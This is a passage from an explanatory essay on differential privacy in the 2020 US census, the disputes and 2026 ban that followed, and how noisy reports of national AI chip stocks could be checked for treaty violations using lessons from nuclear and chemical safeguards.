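The system also produced implausible results. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a census block in a bend of the Chicago River that was entirely water but had 14 residents in the published figures. An error of 14 people is negligible for Chicago as a whole but obvious to anyone looking at that block.

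### What researchers found about redistricting

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) was the most influential criticism. It compared the published 2010 census figures with the Bureau's April 2021 demonstration data, which came from running TopDown on the same census. TopDown systematically undercounted people in precincts that were mixed by race or party. Since map-makers build districts out of precincts, the errors could add up to racial or partisan biases that were hard to predict.

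Kenny and colleagues also warned of a conflict with the "one person, one vote" rule. US courts expect a state's congressional districts to have nearly equal populations, and legislatures often balance them to within one person. Nobody can do that reliably with noisy block counts, because districts with equal published populations would still differ in actual population.

Third, they found that they could still predict a person's race from a surname and address despite the noise. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), a group that included Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that such predictions use patterns across whole neighbourhoods and would work just as well if the person had never filled in a census form. This is the same argument as in the example of Alice and smoking. The reply is right about what differential privacy guarantees, though it may not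 satisfy someone who expected the noise to keep their race private.

*Census TopDown* (2021) found less cause for concern. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues examined reconstructed data for Texas and concluded that map-makers could still draw districts with tolerable population balance and detect racially polarised voting. The Bureau also raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61 after it released the demonstration data that Kenny and colleagues used, so the published census should contain smaller errors than they measured.

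In 2023 the Bureau released the noisy counts from before the tidying stage, which let outsiders separate the error due to noise from the error due to tidying. *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) found that the raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. TopDown's tidying made them more accurate overall, because it used the more reliable counts for large areas to correct those for small ones. The final figures were about as accurate as those from swapping. Errors from either method were mostly no greater than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people.

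Users had therefore worked with errors of a similar size for three decades. Ruggles, who doubts that the Bureau needed the new method, told The Center Square that the Bureau added so little noise to the 2020 data that they were "virtually unaffected". Part of the anger seems to have come from learning that the noise was there. Ted writes that the inaccuracies had become "a lot more transparent, and therefore impossible to ignore", but acknowledges that some demographers had to work with worse data and resented how the Bureau had communicated the change.

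### Two lawsuits and no ruling on noise

Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the Bureau was about to give the state false figures for drawing its districts. In June, a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method. The Bureau had not yet produced the final figures, so Alabama could not show that they would harm it. The state dropped the case in September.

A group of Florida Republicans sued in September 2025, claiming that two census methods had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. One was differential privacy. The other filled in missing data for group quarters such as nursing homes and student halls, which the pandemic had made hard to count. The plaintiffs wanted a new 2020 census report without either method, and a ban on both in the 2030 census.

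The claim about noise had an obvious weakness, because the Bureau kept state totals exact. Cory McCartan, a statistician who analysed the data for opponents of the suit, told The Center Square that differential privacy had no effect on the number of seats any state received. The plaintiffs also relied on a survey suggesting that the census had missed about 3.5 per cent of Florida's population, or roughly three quarters of a million people, but the noise did not cause that undercount.

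The judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 without deciding any of this. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs sued under a law with a four-year time limit, which started when the Bureau did what they objected to. The Bureau released the redistricting data by 12 August 2021, and the plaintiffs filed on 15 September 2025, 34 days too late.

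The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later but dropped the claim about differential privacy. Their remaining claim challenged the missing-data method, which had added only 16,500 people to Florida's count. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the court dismissed this complaint too, on 7 July, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They appealed, and the US Supreme Court docketed the case on 18 August. In *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, ask the justices to uphold the dismissal. They present two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge the missing-data method, and whether the plaintiffs sued too late. So even a full hearing would be unlikely to settle whether the Bureau may lawfully add noise to census figures.

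### The Commerce Department bans noise

The Department of Commerce settled the question by policy before any court ruled on it. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), its order of 4 June 2026, forbids noise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis and makes coarsening the preferred method. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. Before releasing each product, the agency's director must review the applicable laws with the department's lawyers.

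The order's brief rationale makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and calls any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* adds that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. At a statisticians' conference in August, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, described the order as a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that session and another argument for the order, which is that users can see and allow for a blank or a broad category but cannot see which figures noise has changed.

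That argument has some force, because readers who see a range such as "20 to 50" know what the agency has left out, whereas a count of 14 people living in a river may make them doubt the other figures. However, users of the 2020 census knew the distribution of the noise and could calculate how far off a raw count was likely to be. They could not do that with swapping, which the order also stops.

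The Bureau reads the ban broadly. It counts swapping as noise, along with synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) when these are the final protection for a published product. It still allows random rounding, which changes figures by chance, because it classes this as a form of coarsening. Whether a random method is permitted therefore depends partly on how the Bureau labels it. According to Hart, an internal board has to approve random rounding for each product, and the 2030 census cannot use it.

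Critics object to both the order and the process behind it. Dwork and six co-authors, including Abowd, argue that coarsening and suppression work well for national totals but fail for detailed data on small areas and industries. They think the order will make statistics less useful, protection weaker, or both. Ted adds that attackers solve equations, which is far easier when they know every published number is exact. Georgetown CCF complains that the department allowed no public comment and overrode its own agencies' technical experts, which it believes is unprecedented. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

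Dwork and her co-authors also see a political motive. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. The protection was meant to prevent this, because federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identifies a person's answers. The quotation shows what one influential supporter wanted, but it does not prove why the department acted, and the order never mentions citizenship.

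The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026) falls between these camps. The non-partisan group takes no position on whether the order should stand, but it separates two decisions. Elected officials and their appointees may properly decide how much accuracy to give up for how much confidentiality, since that is a judgement about values. Statisticians should then determine which method achieves the chosen balance with the least loss. The order does some of both, because it announces a priority and rules out a class of methods. The Data Foundation suggests reading it as a decision about how far an agency may alter published figures, but concedes that the boundary is ambiguous.

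The same distinction counts against the Bureau's earlier conduct. At the August session, Hart called ε a policy choice that "hides as a technical" one, and wrote afterwards that Bureau staff had long presented it as technical. The choice of ε deserved a more open debate than it got, because it determines how wrong a town's published population may be.

### What the ban has changed so far

The order does not relax the legal duty of confidentiality. According to Hart, Bureau leaders said in August that reconstructing and identifying individual answers is still unacceptable. If the agencies must protect people as well as before without using noise, they will have to publish less detail. Michael Hawes, the Bureau official who chaired the session, acknowledged, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." The leaders also said they would not discontinue any product because of the order. But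 an employee quoted anonymously in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) called the policy "the end of a lot of our data production" if it stays in force.

The order will not affect most economic indicators, which already rely on suppression. But County Business Patterns, which counts businesses by place and industry, needs a new method. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. NPR notes that a new administration could revoke the order before that census, so the Bureau may have to prepare for one policy and carry out another.

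The Bureau still adds noise to one group of products, those of the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, which include the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The programme depends on employment records that states supply voluntarily, and about a dozen states' agreements with the Bureau require noise. The Bureau will keep adding noise to the whole programme until it and those states revise the agreements.

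The first visible effect was a delay to figures from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey that provides local statistics on income, housing, health insurance and other topics. The one-year figures usually come out in September. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 figures, because it was looking for a way to release them that complied with the order. A month later the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for a solution. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), warned that community-level data might become less timely, less useful and less detailed.

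The Bureau published the figures on 29 October. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) notes that they were the first ACS data under the new policy. According to a Census Bureau notice (2026), the main tables included only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter supplementary set included only areas with at least 20,000. Both limits are the same as in earlier years, so the Bureau did not comply with the policy by raising them and dropping smaller places. It could still have merged categories or withheld entries within tables.

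The October release did not have to be free of noise either. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain added noise, as long as it adds no more, and it does not expect the ACS to comply fully until 2029. Comparing the 2025 tables with the 2024 tables therefore shows an early stage of the change.

The five-year figures will be a harder test because they cover small towns and neighbourhoods, where coarsening and suppression remove the most detail. The Bureau combines five years of answers to publish statistics for these places. On 4 December it said that it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 figures in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026) reports that the Bureau gave no exact date and promised details and guidance at publication.

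### What a compute report can borrow

The US experience suggests that openness about noise makes a method easier to criticize, at least at first. Swapping remained in use for three censuses partly because nobody outside the Census Bureau could measure how much it changed the figures. Country A can't keep its noise level secret, because rivals need to know how noisy its total is. It should publish the standard deviation, the protected difference and ε from the start, and explain in advance that some figures will look odd.

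The Bureau prepared its users by running TopDown on the 2010 census and letting them compare the results with figures they already had. A state that has never published its chip holdings cannot do the same, because the comparison would reveal a true total. Parties to an agreement could practise on invented data instead. They should also treat the strength of the noise as a political decision from the beginning and negotiate it openly among themselves. Much of the resentment over ε = 19.61 came from people who felt that technicians had chosen the value for them.

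Tidying the figures is riskier for a compute report than it was for the census. In the last section, the noise in Country A's low-priority regional figures had a standard deviation of 707,000. South's true figure is 500,000, so about 24 per cent of its reports would show a negative number of chips. If Country A replaced those with zero, South's published figures would average about 600,000, which is 20 per cent too high. A rival who averaged many reports would remove much of the noise but none of this bias, and might accuse Country A of exaggerating. Publishing the negative figures would look silly but be more honest. Dropping figures that need so much noise would be better still.

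Keeping some totals exact also worked well. The Bureau added no noise to state populations, so it could refute the charge that noise had moved seats in Congress. Numbers with direct legal consequences should generally be kept free of noise. For Country A, that number is the national total, which may also be what the government most wants to hide. A published band with one edge at the ceiling would therefore suit it better than an exact figure.

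An agreement should also say what happens if one party's government turns against the method. A single order immediately banned noise at two American agencies, and a treaty that let national statistical offices choose their own methods could lose a common standard just as quickly. Written commitments to outside parties may help prevent this. The Bureau kept noise in its workforce data after the ban, at least temporarily, because it had made such a commitment.

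Other parts of the census experience do not apply to a compute report. The census has hundreds of millions of tiny contributors, so noise that hides one of them barely changes the figure for a large area. Country A has only ten contributors. Under the budget in the last section, if fresh noise is added to each of twenty reports, hiding a difference of 50,000 in the country's total requires noise with a standard deviation of about 224,000, or 11 per cent of that total. This error would be in the report's headline figure, whereas the errors that census users complained about mostly disappear in large areas.

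The Census Bureau also has little to gain from any particular draw of the noise. Critics accused it of choosing a bad method, and one wrote that it had "defrauded" the public, but even the Florida plaintiffs did not allege that staff had picked the random numbers to suit themselves. A state reporting its own chips has a strong motive to pick numbers that suit it. If Country A secretly held 2,100,000 H100-equivalents, it could add "noise" of minus 100,000, publish 2,000,000 and appear to comply. Rivals would have no reason to take its word that the noise was random, so they would want proof.

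## Detecting violations when the figures are noisy

Noise that protects a country's secrets can also hide a violation, even when the country draws the noise fairly. Suppose Country A holds 2,150,000 H100-equivalents, which is 150,000 over its ceiling. It could add noise to the true total and hope that the excess does not show, or it could leave out the extra chips and add noise to a false total of 2,000,000. The inspectorate can look for the excess in the first report by studying that report alone. The second report contains no trace of the extra chips, so the inspectorate has to compare it with outside evidence.

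### An excess in a truthful report

Even when Country A complies, about half of its noisy reports come out above the ceiling. The inspectorate therefore needs an alarm threshold above the ceiling, and how far above depends on the false-alarm rate it will accept. If the noise is Gaussian and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the ceiling, a state exactly at its ceiling sets off a false alarm in 5 per cent of its reports. With a standard deviation of 50,000, the threshold is about 2,082,000.

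A real excess, v, moves the whole bell curve up by v. The report then sets off the alarm unless the noise pulls the figure back below the threshold, so

detection probability = Φ(v/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With an excess of 150,000 and noise of 50,000, v/σ is 3, and Φ(1.355) is about 91 per cent.

| Noise (σ) | Alarm threshold | Chance of catching an excess of 150,000 | Excess caught 95% of the time |
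|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,082,000 | 91% | 164,000 |
| 101,000 | 2,166,000 | 44% | 332,000 |
| 224,000 | 2,368,000 | 16.5% | 737,000 |

The three noise levels are those needed to hide a difference of 50,000 at ρ = 0.5 in a single report, in the last of twenty square-root reports, and in each of twenty reports with fresh noise. The last column is 3.29σ because an excess of 1.645σ only brings the average report up to the threshold, and it takes another 1.645σ to keep 95 per cent of reports above it. With noise of 224,000, Country A would have to exceed its ceiling by more than a third before one report could reliably reveal the violation.

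States can protect themselves against false alarms by staying below the ceiling. If Country A held 1,900,000 and added noise of 50,000, the chance of a false alarm in any one report would be about 1 in 7,500.

### A stock left out of the report

Now suppose Country A hides the extra 150,000. The inspectorate makes its own estimate of the national stock, perhaps from import data, power records and satellite images, with a standard deviation of 60,000. It then subtracts the published figure from this estimate. If Country A is honest, the gap comes only from the inspectorate's error and Country A's noise. These are independent, so their variances add and the gap has a standard deviation of √(60,000² + σ²), which replaces σ in the formula.

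| Noise (σ) | Chance of catching a hidden 150,000 | Hidden stock caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 197,000 |
| 50,000 | 61% | 257,000 |
| 101,000 | 36% | 386,000 |
| 224,000 | 16% | 763,000 |

In Country A's case the inspectorate can get around the noise by ignoring the published figure and comparing its own estimate directly with the ceiling, which brings the detection probability back to 80 per cent. This works because Country A claims to be exactly at the ceiling. If a state declares 1,700,000 and hides 150,000, its real stock is still under the ceiling, and only a comparison with the declared figure can show that the declaration is false. Noise is therefore most harmful when an agreement depends on accurate declarations, for example because inspectors use them to plan visits. Giving the inspectorate the exact figure would avoid the problem.

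### The limit on any test

A cleverer test would not help much with small violations. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change, including the set that triggers an alarm. If the true total changes by the protected difference, the chance of an alarm can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that this limit holds for any test, even one run by someone who knows exactly how the noise works. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection probability is at most 5 × 2.718, or 13.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for alarms raised at random at the same rate.

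Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that the connection runs both ways. If F is the chance of a false alarm and M is the chance of missing a real change, a method is differentially private if and only if every test satisfies both of these conditions for every pair of neighbouring datasets:

F + e^ε × M ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × F + M ≥ 1 − δ

A state cannot keep the formal guarantee and also give the inspectorate a better test for changes as small as the protected difference, because the guarantee is that no such test exists. The guarantee covers only tests on the report, however, and does not limit what inspectors can learn by counting chips.

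Laplace noise with a scale of 50,000 reaches the limit exactly, leaving a 13.6 per cent chance of catching an excess of 50,000. The chance rises to 37 per cent for an excess of 100,000, 75 per cent for 150,000 and 91 per cent for 200,000. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, 71,000, it would be 17 per cent for an excess of 50,000 and 68 per cent for 150,000. For a single report, Laplace noise therefore hides the small difference better and makes the large one easier to detect. There may be some room for improvement, because the formula in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) would allow a test to catch up to 95 per cent of changes three times the protected difference.

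### Choosing the protected difference

The protected difference must be well below the smallest violation that matters. A government that insists on hiding differences of 150,000 is also asking other states to overlook violations of that size.

A definition of privacy for Gaussian noise helps show how far apart the two should be. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure protection by how hard it is to tell two bell curves apart. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly accepted. The 2019 paper's measure, μ, is the protected difference divided by σ, and its curve for the two kinds of error is the detection formula above in another form. Dong, Roth and Su consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 "basically non-private", and they show that μ grows in proportion to the size of the change.

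An inspectorate wants violations to be in the range that Dong and colleagues call non-private. To catch 95 per cent of them with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it needs the ratio of the violation's size to the noise's standard deviation to be 3.29. The smallest violation that matters should then be about three times the protected difference if the state accepts a μ of 1, or about seven times if it wants 0.5.

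If the parties must catch an excess of 150,000 with 95 per cent probability in any one report, the noise can be no more than about 45,600. If Country A files twenty reports by the square-root method with ρ = 0.5 (equivalent to μ = 1), it can then protect differences of only about 23,000. If it protects differences of 50,000 instead, the parties can reliably detect only an excess of 332,000 or more in the last report, which is 17 per cent of the ceiling.

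The parties could allow for this by setting the ceiling below the level they fear. If they considered 2,332,000 chips dangerous, a ceiling of 2,000,000 would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a state that reached 2,332,000. States that comply would give up 332,000 chips so that each state could keep 50,000 secret.

A state that wants privacy for legitimate reasons and a state that plans to cheat will both ask for a large protected difference, so nobody can tell them apart by the request. It seems safer for negotiators to agree first on the smallest violation they need to detect, and then work out how much noise can be added without hiding it.

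### What repeated reports add

Each new report gives the inspectorate and rivals the same additional evidence. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how fast the limit on a test's detection rate can rise as reports accumulate. If each report has an ε of 1, no test can catch a change equal to the protected difference more than 13.6 per cent of the time after one report, 37 per cent after two and 62 per cent after four.

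The next table covers five years of Country A's Gaussian reports, with a protected difference of 50,000 and a total ρ of 0.5. It assumes a constant excess of 150,000 from the first report and a single test, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, on the best weighted average of the reports so far. The rival again tries to tell which of two equally likely totals, 50,000 apart, is correct.

| Reports so far | Fresh noise: excess caught | Fresh noise: rival is right | Square-root method: excess caught | Square-root method: rival is right |
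|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 54% | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 38% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| 8 | 60% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| 20 | 91% | 69% | 91% | 69% |

Both methods eventually catch the same share of such excesses, but the square-root method catches them much sooner. After two years it has caught 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for fresh noise, and it raises the rival's success rate by only 6 percentage points. An inspectorate should prefer it, because an excess found only after five years may already have done its harm.

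Testing every report separately also makes false alarms more likely overall. With fresh noise in each report and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, a compliant Country A would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in twenty reports. The inspectorate could raise the threshold until that chance fell to 5 per cent, but it would then have just over a one in four chance of ever catching the constant excess of 150,000. The parties should therefore agree in advance when the inspectorate will run its tests and how many reports each test will cover.

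A violator can also build up slowly, which makes detection harder. If Country A's excess grew by 7,500 a quarter and reached 150,000 in the twentieth report, a test on the plain average of all twenty fresh-noise reports would catch it about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent if the excess were 150,000 throughout. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent problem protracted diversion. An older analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors would not meet their goals for detecting it at a plant handling 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year unless the plant had special design features.

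### Plutonium that nobody can account for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with uncertain totals for decades, although nobody deliberately adds noise to their figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian plutonium to weapons. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, it compares the amount of plutonium that should be there with the amount that inspectors and operators measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for.

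*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) explains why violations are hard to detect when measurements are noisy. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. But measurement errors at reprocessing plants are typically about 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. The agency used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect as 3.29 × σ × A, where σ is the relative error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. The factor of 3.29 corresponds to a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection.

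In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to Rokkasho, a very large plant that Japan was planning. According to Lyman, Miller found that with one inventory a year, the accounts could reliably reveal a loss only if it reached 246 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) gives a design output of 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, which lowers the figure to about 217 kilograms. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms in an annual inventory would be about 6.4 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. These are still estimates, because the plant is unfinished and its completion date has slipped repeatedly (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

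In January 2003 the newspaper Dawn reported that an older Japanese plant, at Tokai, had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than expected. An official blamed the shortfall mostly on measurement problems and miscalculations. According to Lyman, Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to the metal casings of the fuel. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, or seven bombs' worth, and Lyman doubts that anyone could know the other amounts so precisely.

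Much of Tokai's shortfall built up because the accounts repeatedly omitted plutonium in the same places. This kind of error grows with every inventory, whereas inspectors can reduce zero-mean noise by averaging. In this respect, a compute report with properly drawn noise is easier to check than a reprocessing plant's accounts.

More frequent checks help nuclear inspectors but would not help a compute inspectorate in the same way. Measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium processed, so a shorter interval between inventories means a smaller error. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms even at a large plant, though Lyman objects that an inventory itself takes about a week. Weekly compute reports would have to share a privacy budget, so after five years an inspectorate looking for a constant excess would know no more from them than it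 would from less frequent ones.

Frequent accounting also helps only if someone acts on the results. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium leaked unnoticed for eight months, until 2005, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounts did give the first warning, before any of the safety instruments.

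Resolving an alarm can take even longer. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, which its operator believed was stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring that material had an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open. It eventually spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and announced in late 1996 that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kilograms. Resolving an alarm could be much easier under a compute agreement, because inspectors can count chips, but the agreement would have to give them the right to do so after an alarm.

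Lyman also thinks that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport passengers do, because missing a real diversion would be much worse. By the formula, if the compute inspectorate accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, its chance of catching an excess of 150,000 through noise of 101,000 would rise from 44 to 74 per cent. But with twenty states at their ceilings reporting every quarter, false alarms would increase from about four a year to sixteen. That might be tolerable if an alarm led only to a confidential recount, but not if it led to a public accusation.

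The IAEA changed its goals to fit what it could measure. It adopted the 3.29 formula as a relaxed standard after acknowledging that it could not meet the 8-kilogram goal, and it later stopped using the formula too. Lyman suspects this helped conceal how poor the accounting was. Parties to a compute agreement would face the same temptation if they chose the noise level first and then described whatever they could still detect as the violation that mattered.

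Independent measurements can make up for some of the weakness in the accounts. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recall that the IAEA's first inspectors at a reprocessing plant, in New York State in 1969, mostly wrote down readings from the operator's instruments. At a later plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from paper recorders on 25 tanks. The operator owned the recorders, but falsifying all of them consistently would have taken a lot of work. A compute inspectorate could make similar use of electricity bills, cooling equipment and delivery records, none of which is precise on its own.

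### Chemical declarations that do not match

Comparing two states' declarations may reveal a false one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing states both report the quantities of certain chemicals they trade. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy occurs when one state declares a transfer above the reporting threshold and the other declares nothing, or when both declare it but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

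Most of these comparisons reveal discrepancies. The OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers between member states in the declarations for 2023, of which 807 were above the threshold. It found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 per cent, involving 89 states. The rate was almost the same for 2019, when the Stimson Center gives 581 discrepancies in 817 transfers, or 71 per cent.

The 89 states are almost certainly not all secretly trading in weapons ingredients. The OPCW follows up with the states concerned, and its other work suggests that paperwork errors are often the cause. In 2024, 108 of its 200 industrial inspections led to a recommendation that the state provide more information in its declarations, and declaration errors sent inspectors to three sites that turned out not to be subject to inspection.

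Exact figures may still be inaccurate. If a compute inspectorate raised an alarm at every mismatch between a chip exporter's figures and an importer's, and states kept records no better than they do for chemicals, its false-alarm rate could be closer to 70 per cent than to 5. Chips should be easier to track than bulk chemicals because they have serial numbers, but a shipment can still leave in one quarter and arrive in another.

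Noise would make such comparisons even harder, especially if both states used it. Suppose an importer leaves 150,000 H100-equivalents out of its declared purchases. If only one of the two states adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50,000 and their records otherwise agree, the inspectorate has a 91 per cent chance of detecting the omission. If both add noise, the chance falls to 68 per cent. Noise also gives a careless or dishonest state an excuse for a mismatch, so it is poorly suited to trade declarations.

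### How well outsiders can count chips

The figure of 60,000 for the inspectorate's own error is an assumption, and public evidence suggests that it may be optimistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

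This is a form of material accounting, and it leaves 22 per cent of the chips not traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. That is a small share of the world's chips, but if all of them were in Country A, they would raise its stock by half.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In one test, an automated classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution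 that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Country A would therefore find it difficult to conceal a stock of 150,000 in one place, but it could divide the stock among 150 sites of 1,000 each. Even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if their owners disguised them. The inspectorate's error is then larger for a state trying to deceive it than for an honest one, although it needs the error to be smaller.

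If the inspectorate could estimate Country A's stock only to within 5 per cent, or 100,000, its chance of catching a hidden 150,000 would be 44 per cent with an exact report and 38 per cent with noise of 50,000. Noise reduces detection less when the outside evidence is poor, because errors in that evidence are already the main obstacle. If the inspectorate's error were only 60,000, the same noise would lower the chance of detection by 19 percentage points.

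Rivals can also use outside evidence. A rival that already knows Country A's total to within 60,000 could combine its estimate with one noisy report. This would reduce its error to about 38,000 if the noise were 50,000, but only to 58,000 if the noise were 224,000. In the second case, the report would reveal almost nothing new, but it would also be almost useless to anyone trying to check it.

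## Proving that the noise was drawn honestly

A state that picks its own noise can use it to hide an excess, then blame chance if anyone later finds the gap. Country A could hide an excess of 100,000 this way. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) describes this as a general weakness of noisy statistics. Its example is a vote on pizza toppings in which the organiser shifts the count towards pineapple and blames the privacy noise for any discrepancy. The organiser cannot publish the noise for others to check, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the true count.

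The same problem can arise when a company reports to auditors. *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* (Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta, which settled a US discrimination case by agreeing to report statistics about its platforms to outside auditors. The paper points out that a company could add excessive noise, claiming to protect its users' privacy, and so escape real scrutiny.

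### What a run of reports can show

If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50,000, an honest draw will be minus 100,000 or lower about 2 per cent of the time. If twenty honest states reported every quarter, one of them would draw a number that low roughly every other quarter. One low report therefore doesn't prove that a state cheated, even if inspectors later count the chips and work out how large the draw was.

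Several reports together can expose a careless cheat. If Country A published exactly 2,000,000 every quarter, the lack of variation would reveal the cheating. It might instead draw genuine noise but keep redrawing until the report fell below the alarm threshold of 2,082,000. No single report would then set off the alarm, but the reports would cluster below the threshold, averaging about 2,048,000 with a standard deviation of 27,000 instead of 50,000. A test that raises an alarm when twenty reports average more than about 2,018,000 would almost certainly catch this.

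A careful cheat would subtract 100,000 from the true total and then add genuine noise. Only outside evidence could reveal this, as with any stock left out of a report. An inspectorate whose estimate had an error of 60,000 would detect the missing 100,000 only about half the time.

Testing the output can also fail to protect the state that publishes it. Sun and He (2025), in *GPM*, constructed fake Gaussian noise for releases with many figures. No feasible test can distinguish it from real Gaussian noise, but anyone with a secret key can remove much of it.

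### Making noise that only one side can see

Biswas and Cormode's solution is for the declarer and the checker to make the noise together, using commitments. A commitment is a cryptographic seal on a number, which hides the number and stops its owner from changing it later. To seal a number x, the owner picks a random key r and publishes g^x × h^r, where g and h are public values in a system of arithmetic that makes it very hard to work backwards to x. Multiplying two seals gives a seal on the sum of their numbers:

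(g^x₁ × h^r₁) × (g^x₂ × h^r₂) = g^(x₁+x₂) × h^(r₁+r₂)

The inspectorate can therefore add up numbers it cannot see.

The noise comes from coin tosses. If Country A counts its chips in thousands, it can toss 10,000 fair coins, count the heads and subtract the expected 5,000. The result has a standard deviation of 50, which represents 50,000 H100-equivalents, and its distribution is very close to a bell curve. Adapted to Country A, the protocol would work like this:

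1. Country A publishes a seal on the number of chips at each of its ten sites.
2. It secretly chooses 10,000 bits, each 0 or 1, and publishes a seal on every one.
3. It gives a zero-knowledge proof for each of these seals, which convinces the inspectorate that the seal contains a 0 or a 1 without revealing which.
4. Country A and the inspectorate then toss 10,000 public coins together. For each coin, both sides seal a large random number, open the seals and add the two numbers, wrapping round at a fixed maximum like the hours on a clock. A sum in the lower half of the range counts as 0 and one in the upper half as 1.
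5. Wherever the public coin is 1, Country A flips its secret bit, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. It leaves the other bits alone.
6. It adds the resulting bits to its true total, then publishes the sum and a key for the combined seal.
7. The inspectorate makes the same flips on the sealed bits, by dividing a seal on 1 by the seal on the bit. It multiplies all the seals together and checks that the key opens the result to the published sum.

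Without step 3, Country A could seal a number such as minus 100 in place of a bit, and that single seal could move the total by about 100,000 chips.

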